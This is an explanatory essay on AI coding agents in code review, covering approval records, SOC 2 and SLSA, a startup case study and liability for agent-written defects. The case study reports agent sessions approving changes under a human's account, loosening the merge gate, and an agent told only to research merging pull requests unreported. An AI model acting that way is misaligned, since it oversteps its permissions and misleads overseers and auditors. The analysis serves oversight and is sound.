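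Maintainers have no reliable way to tell when a contributor lies about using AI. Among the flagged pull requests that Raskin and colleagues examined, 13.9% disclosed AI use at the outset and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. The disclosure rate may be higher among careful contributors, whom maintainers are less likely to flag. If contributors disclosed AI use in 14 of 100 AI-written pull requests, a project that bans AI could confidently reject those 14 but would have to guess about the other 86. Guessing from style will wrongly flag some beginners who wrote every line themselves.

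A rule that maintainers can't enforce is still useful because honest contributors follow it, and maintainers can cite it when closing a pull request instead of debating the code. The Linux kernel's policy began without a commitment to enforce it. Sasha Levin, who pushed for the policy at a 2025 meeting of maintainers, promised only to write it down, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

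Newcomers probably lose most from the restrictions. Lamb puts users first, then gives priority to previous contributors, changes that other contributors have approved, and GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history. He concedes that this makes it harder for people without a record to build one, though he expects motivated ones to manage. Pipeline Mag argues that projects should judge the change, not the sender, using reasons anyone can check, such as a failed build or a duplicate. Bots could do much of this checking with little effort and treat month-old accounts fairly. But they would not catch correct code that solves the wrong problem or one that nobody has, which is Lamb's main complaint.

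A few projects have decided they don't need outsiders' code. MacManus (2026) reports in *PRs NOT Welcome* that the drawing tool tldraw and the agent toolkit Flue refuse all outside pull requests, and that their maintainers prefer to have their own agents write the changes. PocketBase, a small database server, has temporarily closed pull requests to outsiders but invites them to open an issue with a link to a fix in their own fork. This makes sense if agents have made code easy to produce, because the outsider's description of the problem is then more useful than the patch. The kernel's developers, by contrast, want a tested fix with each bug report, because many of the reports they receive turn out to be invalid and an assistant that can find a bug can nearly always fix it.

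## Proving who approved a change

Every patch to the Linux kernel carries the name of a person who takes responsibility for it. Companies use a similar record, the approval on a pull request, to show auditors and customers that a second person agreed to a change. This record works as evidence only if no one else uses the approver's account, but many coding agents now work through people's accounts.

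### What an approval record contains

When a reviewer approves a pull request, GitHub stores the reviewer's account, the state of the review ("APPROVED"), the time, and the identifier of the commit under review, according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*. Reviewers can approve without commenting, but they must explain a request for changes.

Suppose the online shop's second developer approves the corrected refund fix at 14:32. GitHub records her account, the approval, the commit and the time. The record would be the same if a coding agent had submitted the approval while she was at lunch. A program can submit an approval with an access token, a key that lets software act for an account, and an approval submitted with her token appears under her name.

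Auditors checking separation of duties cannot watch every review, but they can sample changes and check that one account wrote each change and another approved it. They have had good reason to treat that approval as a second person's judgement. When only people used the accounts, even a reviewer who had read nothing had at least decided to approve the change. If an agent submits the approval, the account's owner may not have made even that decision.

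### What SOC 2 and SLSA demand

SOC 2 is an audit report that business customers often request before they trust a software company with their data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria for it in *Trust Services Criteria* (2020). Criterion CC8.1 calls for a company to authorise, document, test, approve and implement changes in a way that meets its objectives. It doesn't specify a number of approvers or require an approver to be human.

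Each criterion has a list of "points of focus". Those for CC8.1 include approving and testing changes before they go live, and having a process for emergencies. Under another criterion, CC5.1, management separates incompatible duties or, where that isn't practical, finds an alternative control. The accounting firm AAFCPAs (2023) says the AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022 without changing the criteria. It adds that the points are considerations rather than criteria.

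A company therefore chooses its own controls, and the auditor tests whether they work. The company has to show that changes were approved in the way it described, whether by a colleague or, for changes to the help pages, by a program. The problem comes when it tells the auditor that a colleague approves every change but lets a program approve some of them.

The criteria are more explicit about identity. The points of focus for CC6.1 include identifying people and software before granting them access, and registering new software before giving it credentials. A company whose agents log in as its employees will find it harder to show that it does this.

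SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a voluntary framework that grades how well an organisation protects its code from tampering. At Level 4, the highest level in the working draft of SLSA's *Source*, two "trusted persons" must agree to each change before it enters a protected branch. A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. The two can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. Both must agree to the final version, so anything added during the review needs review too. The published version keeps these rules.

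The framework contains much less about how carefully the two people must review a change. The draft defines approval as endorsing a change, and reviews "should", not "must", cover the security of the code, so two people who had only skimmed the refund fix could meet the requirement.

If an agent uploads a change from its own account, the uploader is not a trusted person, so on a literal reading two people have to review the change. An organisation may exempt a "trusted robot", such as a bot that updates dependencies, provided no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent doesn't fit that description well, because it writes whatever one developer's prompt asks for.

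### Twelve weeks at Bashi AI

Bashi AI, a London startup, makes software that reads companies' confidential financial documents for lenders. In autumn 2026 it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit and planned to offer approvals on GitHub as evidence that it controlled its changes. *Who Approved This?* examines whether those approvals were adequate evidence. Adam Manji Bashi, the company's technical lead, wrote it about his own team of himself and two engineers.

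The team merged 786 pull requests between 21 July and 16 October. By the study's count, agents had a part in at least 657 of them. An explicit sign of this, such as a commit naming the agent as co-author, appeared in 229. The other 428 had no such sign but came from the lead's account, which his agents used for nearly all of his work. Session transcripts covered 342 of those 428, and for 330 they contained the command that opened the pull request.

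The lead ran many sessions of Claude Code at once. One session reviewed the engineers' pull requests, confirmed that the checks had passed, and approved the pull requests through his GitHub account. He had designed the process this way, and no agent had its own account. Later sessions merged the changes, usually through the same account.

To find out how often this happened, he searched the transcripts for approval commands and matched them with the approvals on GitHub. His account had approved 86 pull requests from the engineers since 28 September, when the team began working under a rule that someone other than the author must approve each change. Agent sessions had submitted all of those approvals. He checked 15 of the matches by hand, and all were correct.

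Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so these were available only because he looked in time. An auditor asking about the same approvals the following spring would have had only GitHub's record.

### A test of the gate

The study then tests whether each merge had the evidence that the company meant to show an auditor. The procedure reads GitHub's records and does not assume that the merge gate worked:

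1. Take the last commit in the pull request before it merged.
2. Look for an approval of exactly that commit, submitted before the merge from an account other than the author's. Ignore it if GitHub has dismissed it or the same reviewer has since changed their verdict.
3. Find the latest run of the required check that started on that commit before the merge. It must have passed, and finished, before the merge.
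4. Pass the merge only if it has both the approval and the check.

The exact commit matters because code often changes after approval. If the shop's developer approves the refund fix at 14:32 and an agent adds a commit at 14:40, she has not approved the version that will merge. At Bashi AI, a later commit cancelled at least one approval on 84 of the 332 pull requests merged under the rule, excluding those from a bot that updates dependencies. Anyone who counted approvals in an exported spreadsheet without removing the cancelled ones would get too high a total.

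An approval can also be out of date by the time a change is merged. On 14 October an agent merged seven linked pull requests into temporary working branches in 58 seconds. Each merge altered the version in the next pull request, so six were merged on approvals of an earlier version, and their checks started 8 to 11 minutes after the merges. This caused no harm. The checks passed, the company's rule didn't cover those branches, and an engineer approved the combined change again before it reached the main branch. But the history shows the technical lead merging six changes on outdated approvals, when the agent had merged them.

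A team's own tools can also record that a merge passed a check when it hadn't. On 1 October, a merge script read a summary of the checks instead of the required check and logged four merges as having passed. Three had failed the required check, and the fourth had no run of it that began before the merge. The test marks all four as failures.

In the first days under the rule, 41 of the 59 merges passed. Agent sessions could change the gate's settings through the lead's account, and in that period they sometimes did, which let changes through before anyone had approved them. From 3 October the gate stayed on, and all 263 merges into the main branch, again excluding the dependency bot's, passed.

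### What the 263 passes leave open

On paper this is a perfect record. The study breaks the 263 merges down by the account that gave the valid approval:

| Account that approved | Account that opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | The technical lead's | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's | 7 |
| The technical lead's, used by an agent session | An engineer's, with signs of an agent | 57 |
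| The technical lead's, used by an agent session | An engineer's, with no such signs | 14 |

The last two rows together cover 71 merges (27%) whose only approval came from an agent session. In 57 of them, an agent had also worked on the code. Every agent at the company ran Claude Code, so those 57 were close to self-review, but GitHub recorded each as one person's work approved by another person.

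The test cannot separate these merges from the others because it uses only the account, the state, the commit and the times. GitHub stores the same four facts whether the lead reads a change, decides to accept it and tells a session to record his decision, or leaves the decision to the session. An auditor who thought there was an even chance of a human decision should therefore still think so after reading the record.

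The lead says he made some of the decisions in the 71 cases himself and left others to sessions with instructions to look hard for faults. He kept no record of which were which, and nobody can now reconstruct it.

The reviews from the engineers' accounts in the other 192 may not have been done by humans alone either. The transcripts came only from the lead's computer, and at least one of the engineers also used agents to review.

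The gap matters for the audit because 43 of the 71 changes had reached customers by the end of the study, and the lead expects an auditor to sample such changes and read the approvals as his own. It also matters for security, because a malicious engineer might have been able to put something harmful into the product with only a model's approval, when the technical lead should have had to approve it.

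### What the reviewers actually did

GitHub can also record a decision that a person did make inaccurately. On 16 October, one engineer approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition". The team first had to fix a fault that could let a wrong figure pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approval state, so it recorded both as ordinary approvals. Both changes merged through the lead's account before anyone had met the condition. The engineer later opened a separate pull request with the missing fix for one of them.

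A reviewer who writes "approved, provided that..." on a GitHub pull request is relying on somebody to read the condition, because a merge script that checks only the review state won't detect it. The reviewer can prevent this by requesting changes and approving once the author has made them.

*Who Approved This?* also asked both engineers whether they had read and understood every changed line of the agent-built pull requests they approved. One answered 3 out of 5 and the other 4. The first explained, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line." This engineer's agents read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer then checked their findings, often against real data, and decided what to post, so the approval was a human decision about what the agents had found.

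Neither engineer could reliably tell whether a person or an agent had prepared a colleague's pull request. They scored 2 and 3 out of 5 on that question.

They agreed about when review was useful. One had run a new test five times and seen it fail three times, although it had passed in CI. The other said that review mattered when the engineer tried something from outside the diff, such as values at the edge of the permitted range, and added little when the engineer just read the diff "like a model would". An approval record has no field for whether the reviewer tried anything like this.

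### How far one company's case goes

The study covers one repository at one company with three developers, and the gate stayed on for two weeks. Bashi ran the agents, held the administrator's rights, chose which incidents to record and analysed the results with Claude's help. Bashi also managed the two engineers who answered the study's questions, and they may have been gentler about the process than they would have been with an outsider. No auditor has examined the evidence, so the account of how one would react is an informed guess.

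The 27% figure therefore can't be generalized to other companies, because the share of these approvals could range from none on a team whose lead reviews everything by hand to nearly all on a team that delegates more. The finding that GitHub's record cannot distinguish the two cases is much more reliable, because it follows from what the record contains. It is also more credible because the company published it about itself shortly before an audit, when doing so was awkward.

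### Giving agents their own identity

The obvious remedy is to stop agents from using people's accounts. GitHub's Copilot, for example, has its own account. Each of its commits names both Copilot and the person who set the task, and links permanently to the session log, which helps with later audits, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). Copilot also signs its commits so that others can verify that the agent made them and that nobody has altered them since, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026). Large customers get an audit log that goes back 180 days, marks events as the work of an agent, and gives the session's identifier and the person who started the session, according to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*.

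With these records, the shop could show who asked for the refund fix, which agent wrote it and what steps the agent took, but not that the person who approved the fix had thought about it. The records exist only if the agent uses its own account.

A separate account also doesn't stop an agent from approving changes. On GitHub, permission to open pull requests includes permission to review them, so one agent could approve another's work and satisfy a rule that requires only a second account. The problem is older than coding agents. In January 2022, GitHub (2022) introduced a setting to stop people from using an automated job to approve their own changes, but still allowed such approvals by default to avoid breaking customers' existing workflows. Copilot's reviews can now also count as approvals if an administrator allows it.

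### Counting only listed people's approvals

*Who Approved This?* therefore proposes that the merge gate count only approvals from people on a list. A repository can have a file of "code owners", who look after particular parts of the program, and a rule that one of them must approve changes to those parts. If the file names only people, agents can still comment and approve, but their approvals don't satisfy the rule. Since November 2025, a company has also been able to require a set number of approvals from a named team for particular branches and folders, according to GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025). The shop could require someone from its payments team to approve any change to the refund code.

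But the list contains accounts rather than people. Bashi AI's technical lead would have been on any such list, and approvals from sessions logged in as him would still have counted. The rule works only if each listed person approves through a login that no agent can reach, for example from a separate device. The same applies to any note of who decided. If the shop asked reviewers to write "I tried the coat and the scarf and got £9", an agent with the reviewer's login could write that too.

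Another loophole opens when the reviewer edits the code. If the shop's second developer corrects the formula on the agent's branch and then approves the pull request, she has approved her own work. GitHub has an option that requires approval from someone other than the last person to add code, but Bashi AI had not switched it on.

### Keeping the settings out of agents' reach

These rules offer little protection if an agent can change them. The lead's account at Bashi AI could approve changes, merge them and administer the gate, so his agent sessions could too. Written instructions were a poor substitute for withholding the permission. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests, and the lead found out from a routine check, not from the agent's report. He later wrote 45 standing corrections for his sessions to read, but technical mechanisms fully enforced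 only three of them.

SLSA defines an administrator as a human. It also requires evidence that a control has operated continuously, and if the control lapses, the claim of continuous operation restarts from a later version of the code. GitHub's settings page shows only the current rules, so a company that wants to prove which rules applied on a past date has to keep its own record of every change to them. A person with administrator's rights can still suspend the control, as people could before there were agents, but the record would then identify a person who could be asked about it.

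### GitHub's rule for people who set the task

Once an agent has its own account, the developer who set the task could provide the second account by approving the result. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, GitHub prevents this for Copilot in repositories that require approvals. The approval of the person who asked for the pull request doesn't count, so someone else has to approve it. These two people are close to SLSA's uploader and reviewer, if we treat the person who set the task as the uploader.

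The rule has no effect in a repository that requires no approvals. GitHub describes it only for Copilot, so a team that sets up an account for a different agent should check whether its developers can approve changes they asked it to make. The rule also excludes only one account and doesn't establish who is using the others. At a company organised like Bashi AI, the approval could come from the technical lead's account without a person giving it.

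Three days after the study ended, Bashi AI's agents were still using the lead's account. The company plans to give them their own identities before the audit and to tell the auditor about the approvals that agents submitted. It has not yet tested most of its recommendations. Even if they all work, an approval will show only that a particular person chose to accept a particular version. The study suggests that a team should also write down what its approvals mean, for example whether the reviewer read every line or checked what the agents found.

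### Whether a person has to approve at all

Vercel, whose agent approves low-risk changes without a human reviewer, argues that compliance frameworks require a well-defined process for managing changes, "not specifically manual peer review". Before its trial, 52% of approvals had no documentation. Now every pull request has a written risk assessment with quotations from the code. Vercel says it remained compliant with SOC 2 throughout.

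The wording of CC8.1 supports Vercel. Vercel is also more open about who approved a change than Bashi AI, which had a stricter rule but a misleading record. An auditor can see that Vercel's agent approved a change under a published rule, and can then judge whether the rule is good enough. Bashi AI's record may name the technical lead as the approver of a change that the lead didn't approve.

The argument is weaker on the new documents' value as evidence. A model writes the assessments, and a fluent explanation of why a change is low-risk doesn't show that the change is correct. The agent's description of the shop's first refund fix was also fluent. Vercel also interprets the rules itself, with help from its head of governance, risk and compliance in applying them, and doesn't quote an auditor.

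A harder objection is that agent approval weakens separation of duties. If an agent approves low-risk changes, one employee can put a change into the live product without any colleague agreeing to it, and a dishonest employee has a reason to make a harmful change look harmless. Vercel limits this risk by requiring human review of payments, security and other sensitive code, which an auditor might accept as the alternative control that CC5.1 allows. The arrangement would not meet SLSA's Level 4 unless Vercel's agent qualified for the exemption for trusted robots. A SOC 2 report doesn't guarantee that two people agreed to every change, so a customer who wants that has to ask for it specifically.

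## Who answers for defects in agent-written code

An approval record may not show whether a person decided anything, but somebody still has to put things right when a change harms customers. Suppose the shop's first refund formula had reached production. A developer gave the issue to the agent, which wrote a formula that divided the discount equally among the items. Her colleague had 25 pull requests to review that day and approved this one without opening the diff. Over the next three months, 4,000 customers who returned the cheaper item in an order were each refunded £2 too little, so the shop owes them £8,000.

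### Cause, repair, blame and payment

People who ask who is responsible for a failure may want to know who caused it, who must repair it, who deserves the blame or who pays, and these questions have different answers.

Under a common legal test, a person's conduct is a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Whoever wrote the issue left out the shop's discount rule. The developer didn't check the result. The agent's maker sold a system that guessed at the rule instead of asking. The approver didn't read the diff, and the employer gave him more reviews than he had time for. If any one of them had acted differently, the customers would probably have received the right amount. All five are therefore causes under this test, and it provides no way to rank them.

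Repair usually falls to whoever knows the code or is on duty. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite earlier research which found that, before agents, developers fixed roughly half of their own defects, mainly because they felt responsible for their code. They also cite a 2026 finding that developers feel less ownership of code as agents become more autonomous. The shop therefore can't count on the developer who set the task to volunteer, and it should name someone to make the repair. An agent could correct the formula in minutes, but a person has to decide how to repay the 4,000 customers and whether to ask others to return what the shop overpaid them.

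Blame depends on what each person could reasonably have done, and several people can deserve it at once. Who pays is simpler at first, because the shop owes its customers the money whoever or whatever wrote the code. The shop might discipline the developer, but it would seldom try to recover £8,000 from her. Whether it can recover anything from the agent's maker depends mostly on the contract between them.

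### The person who submits the code

The simplest rule is that whoever submits the code answers for it, as with the Linux kernel's sign-off. Bakker (2026) applies this rule within a team in *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews*, arguing that developers are responsible for the pull requests they create, whether or not an agent wrote them. They don't need to know every line, but they must understand what the change does and what could go wrong, and they must test it properly. If colleagues trust one another to do this and the automatic checks are good enough, Bakker would merge many pull requests without further review.

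Nobody read the code in the refund case, but under this rule the developer is clearly responsible for it because she submitted it without checking it. The rule also gives her a good reason to check next time.

But this rule assumes that the submitter can judge the work. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, one participant understood the expected output "but not all of the implementation", ran the tests and accepted the code. Holding that person responsible would not have helped them find a defect. The rule can also be unfair if the employer has demanded more output than anyone could check. And some changes have no obvious submitter. At Meta, one prompt written months ago can produce up to 2,000 diffs a day.

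### The team

Many developers think the author and the reviewer share responsibility. For *Accountability in Code Review*, Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025) interviewed 16 software engineers and then held four focus groups with 23 participants. In the first hour of each group, participants reviewed prepared code in assigned roles, such as junior developer or team lead. In the second hour, they discussed ChatGPT's reviews of code that 18 of them had written and submitted.

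The engineers said that personal standards, integrity, pride and reputation made them feel accountable while writing code. Once colleagues began to review the code, the engineers described its quality as a shared responsibility. One said that a reviewer who approves a change is "also on the line at that point".

ChatGPT's reviews did not have this effect. Participants often praised its comments, but several pointed out that nobody can hold a model accountable, which left the code's author solely responsible. A follow-up study, *Engagement in Code Review* (Alami et al., 2025), similarly found that engineers whose code a language model reviewed felt answerable to their own professional standards instead of to their peers.

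The 2025 accountability study measured what people said they felt, not whether they wrote better code or owned up to failures. The focus groups were freelancers playing roles for two hours in February 2024. Some of their complaints, such as the AI reviewer's inability to see the rest of the code, are out of date. Their main objection still applies because newer models also have no reputation to lose. The study also covered only AI review of human-written code. If an agent writes the code as well, the pride people take in writing it may disappear too.

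Shared responsibility works poorly when nobody reads the code. The developer in the refund case relied on her colleague to catch mistakes, and he assumed she already had. Each might have been more careful alone. A developer quoted by the newsletter Engineering Enablement refused to leave the final review to AI because "my approval puts my name on it". That is a good reason to read a change before approving it, but the approver in the refund case didn't read it. A team can sensibly share the repair work, but sharing the blame equally would hide that both people skipped a check.

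### Whoever designed the gate

Somebody at the shop decided that refund code could reach customers with one approval from a person who had 25 reviews to do that day. At roughly 40 minutes each, based on Google's data, those reviews would take almost 17 hours, so it was predictable that a change would go unread.

This is why the unread case is a strong argument for holding the gate's designer responsible. If the shop had exempted changes to refund code from human review, the person who wrote the exemption would have chosen in advance to release them unread, and should answer for that choice. The designer has a much better defence if the gate required a review and the reviewer had plenty of time but skipped it.

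A gate may have no clear designer, because it may come from a committee or a default setting that nobody examined. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) describes a feature of the coding tool Cursor that can approve pull requests up to a level of risk chosen by the customer. The customer sets the level once, and it then applies to changes that nobody had in mind at the time. A company that uses such a feature should record who chose the level and give that person the job of checking what gets through.

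The person responsible for a gate isn't necessarily at fault for every defect that passes it. A rule that lets through one small error in 10,000 changes may be a good one, but its designer should still have to notice the errors and tighten the rule if they become more frequent or more harmful.

### The agent's maker

The best reason to make the agent's maker bear part of the cost is that only the maker can change the product. It also learns of failures from many customers and can spread the cost through its prices. An American judge, Roger Traynor, made a similar argument about insurance in 1944 to support holding manufacturers liable without proof of negligence. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticises AI providers for disclaiming later harms from their products while the presence of a "human in the loop" shifts liability to users and contractors.

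The maker should bear only a small share of the responsibility for the refund failure, because it had no way to know the shop's rule and a competent human contractor could have misread the same sentence. The shop would have a much stronger complaint if the agent had ignored a written instruction, deleted a failing test or reported a check that it never ran.

The complaint is also stronger if the maker sells the approval as well as the code, because its product replaces the colleague who should have read the change. Makers can reduce this risk through design. Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a second model, instead of the user, checks the agent's actions. According to Farrag and Saber, its default settings block the agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved.

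On these facts, the employer and whoever set its review rules are most responsible, because they controlled both the workload and the review that code had to pass. The developer is also at fault, because testing one order with unequal prices would have exposed the error.

### Why the nearest person gets the blame

In practice, the approver may get most of the blame because their name is on the record. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame a human operator who had limited control over an automated system. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that here the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

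Elish gives the example of the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the automatic braking installed by the car's manufacturer. Yet the local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Prosecutors later charged the driver with negligent homicide. Elish objects that Uber had designed a job that required someone to watch a machine for hours and then take over in a second, which people are bad at. This objection doesn't depend on the driver being blameless, and the driver may well have been looking at a phone.

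An approver with 17 hours of reviews to do in a day has no real control over what he approves, so it would be unfair to blame him for defects he misses. It would be fair if he had only two pull requests to read and a free afternoon.

Elish notes that not every complex system has a moral crumple zone. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and press reports blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and investigators had months to find the software error before the public heard about it. Operators are at greater risk of being blamed when a failure is public from the start and people want an immediate explanation.

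Some experiments complicate Elish's account by suggesting that people are often willing to blame machines. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), participants often blamed automated drivers about as much as human drivers in similar roles. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that blame depended on which party, human or machine, had broken a norm. By that standard, an approver who skipped a required review would attract blame for breaking a rule, whether or not he was the only human involved.

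But a court can't make an agent pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to the machine's share of the blame. They asked each of 199 Americans to act as a juror in two of four invented cases, one of which involved an AI system that deleted important business data. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that provided the AI, its user and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case.

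The researchers then told participants that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. One participant had originally given 10% to the victim, 40% to the provider, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The participant then lowered the provider's share to 30%, rather than adding the AI's 15% to it, and raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%.

That was an extreme response, but smaller shifts were common. In 71 (73%) of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, participants moved some of its share to the victim or the user. Most of these people may have scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. Even after allowing for that, participants shifted extra blame onto the victim or the user in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%). They read short descriptions and never discussed them with other jurors, so a real jury might decide differently. Still, the results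 suggest how blaming the agent could protect its maker.

### Amazon's outages

Amazon and reporters agree on many of the facts about the company's recent outages but dispute the cause. In December 2025, a spending tracker for customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, failed in one of AWS's 39 regions. The Financial Times linked the failure to Amazon's AI coding tools. According to The Decoder, the newspaper reported that AWS gave these tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which was normally required.

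Amazon replied in February that user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls", had caused the problem, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, requests authorisation by default.

The two accounts are compatible, since the permissions may have made the outage possible while an action by the agent triggered it. Amazon denied the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage but said it had added safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack pointed out that Amazon hadn't specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

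Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including one that stopped customers from checking out for six hours (Roytburg, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, 2026). A briefing note for an internal meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents" (Ars Technica, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, 2026). Roytburg reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting, and that someone had removed the reference to AI from the later one.

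Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. The company said that "the cause was unrelated to AI" and faulted its own systems for letting the engineer's error spread so far. If the engineer would not have made the error without the advice, the advice was one of its causes. That would be true even if the engineer was to blame for not checking the advice, which may be what Amazon means.

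Accounts also differ on which review rules changed. According to the Ars Technica headline, senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes, but Amazon called reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI false. Roytburg cites a CNBC report on a note in which the executive Dave Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the website. The only changes Amazon has confirmed are the peer review rule at AWS and updated guidance for staff in its shopping business.

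Both incidents are mainly evidence of the dangers of broad permissions and unchecked advice. In these accounts, nobody merged an agent's faulty pull request without reading it.

### What vendors' terms promise

Contracts usually leave the customer to pay for defects. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February. Vendors generally gave users the rights to the output and made them responsible for its correctness and legality, however much of the work an agent had done alone.

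Anthropic's consumer terms capped its liability at $100 or the amount the customer had paid, whichever was greater. A shop that had paid $600 to use an agent under those terms could have recovered at most $600 of any loss, and only if it had a valid claim.

An *indemnity* is a promise to cover the cost of certain claims by others. OpenAI offered business customers an indemnity for output unless they had disabled or ignored relevant citation, filtering or safety features. Such indemnities typically cover claims that the output infringes someone's copyright or other intellectual property, so they would not help with a wrong refund caused by a defect in the code. Replit and Cursor instead required users to compensate them for certain losses or claims arising from use of the product.

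Several vendors also require users to check the output. According to Farrag and Saber, GitHub's terms for individuals require users to review, test and validate output before using it, so an individual who merged the refund fix unread would have broken those terms. The three GitHub documents they examined for large customers contain no such duty, though other law might still impose one. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions. On an ordinary reading, the user remains responsible even after leaving the evaluation to Cursor's own approval feature.

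### The EU's new rules

European law will make it easier for some victims to claim compensation, even if nobody can establish who read the code. *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the European Union's product liability rules from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 rules still cover earlier products.

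*EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) explains that the directive treats software, including online services and AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, whether a person or an agent wrote the faulty code. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that the victim doesn't use professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the customers whose refunds were £2 short would have to rely on their contracts and consumer law.

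Suppose instead that the shop sells in Ireland and that a faulty update to its phone app wipes a customer's family photographs. She could claim against the shop as the app's manufacturer. A court could order the shop to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the agent's session logs, and could presume that the app was defective if the shop refused. The shop couldn't use its terms and conditions to exclude this liability.

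It is much less clear whether she could claim against the agent's maker. The maker of a defective component can be liable too, but under the directive's preamble, "the mere source code of software" is not a product. A court would have to decide whether code that an agent wrote for the shop counts as a component supplied by the agent's maker. The shop couldn't use the directive to recover its own business losses, because only natural persons can claim under it.

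The directive also excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who merges a stranger's faulty patch into such software is therefore not liable under the directive, but a company that builds the software into a product it sells can be.

The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law adopted in 2024, aims to prevent security flaws rather than compensate victims. It applies to most software and hardware that can connect to a device or network. As adopted, it requires manufacturers from 11 December 2027 to design products securely, take care over the third-party components they include, and deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a fuller report within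 72 hours.

The shop's phone app would fall under the act, but a website that only sells goods generally would not. If an agent added a vulnerable package to the app, the shop, as the manufacturer, would have to deal with it. The refund formula was not a security flaw, so the act would not apply to it.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but Farrag and Saber found nothing in its classification that makes coding agents high-risk.

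### The position in the United States

No US jurisdiction has enacted strict liability for AI products, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Victims therefore often have to prove negligence, which means showing that somebody owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it and caused their loss. Merging a change without reading it could count as such a failure if a reasonable company would have read it. That would be easier to argue for code that controls a medical device than for code that displays a help page. Most states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, so the refund customers would again depend mainly on their contracts.

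An employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence in the course of their work. In one Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a jury found an employee 19% at fault and the employer 45%. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% put the employer above the state's 60% threshold, making it liable for all the damages the victim could recover. Some scholars would treat an AI agent like an employee and assign its share of the fault to the company that deploys it, but the law currently doesn't assign any fault to an agent.

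State rules also determine how much each defendant pays. Suppose a victim loses $100,000 and a jury finds the victim 1% at fault, the agent's maker 1% and a small software company 98%. If each defendant pays only for its own share, the maker owes $1,000. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the full $99,000 from either defendant, so the maker may have to pay all of it if the small company is bankrupt. Many states use a compromise between the two rules.

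A 2026 Colorado law divides fault between the developers and deployers of automated decision-making systems, but only in certain discrimination cases. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow exception for AI that would make anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care jointly and severally liable. If both the shop and the agent's maker had been careless, a victim could recover full compensation from either and leave the two companies to argue over their shares.
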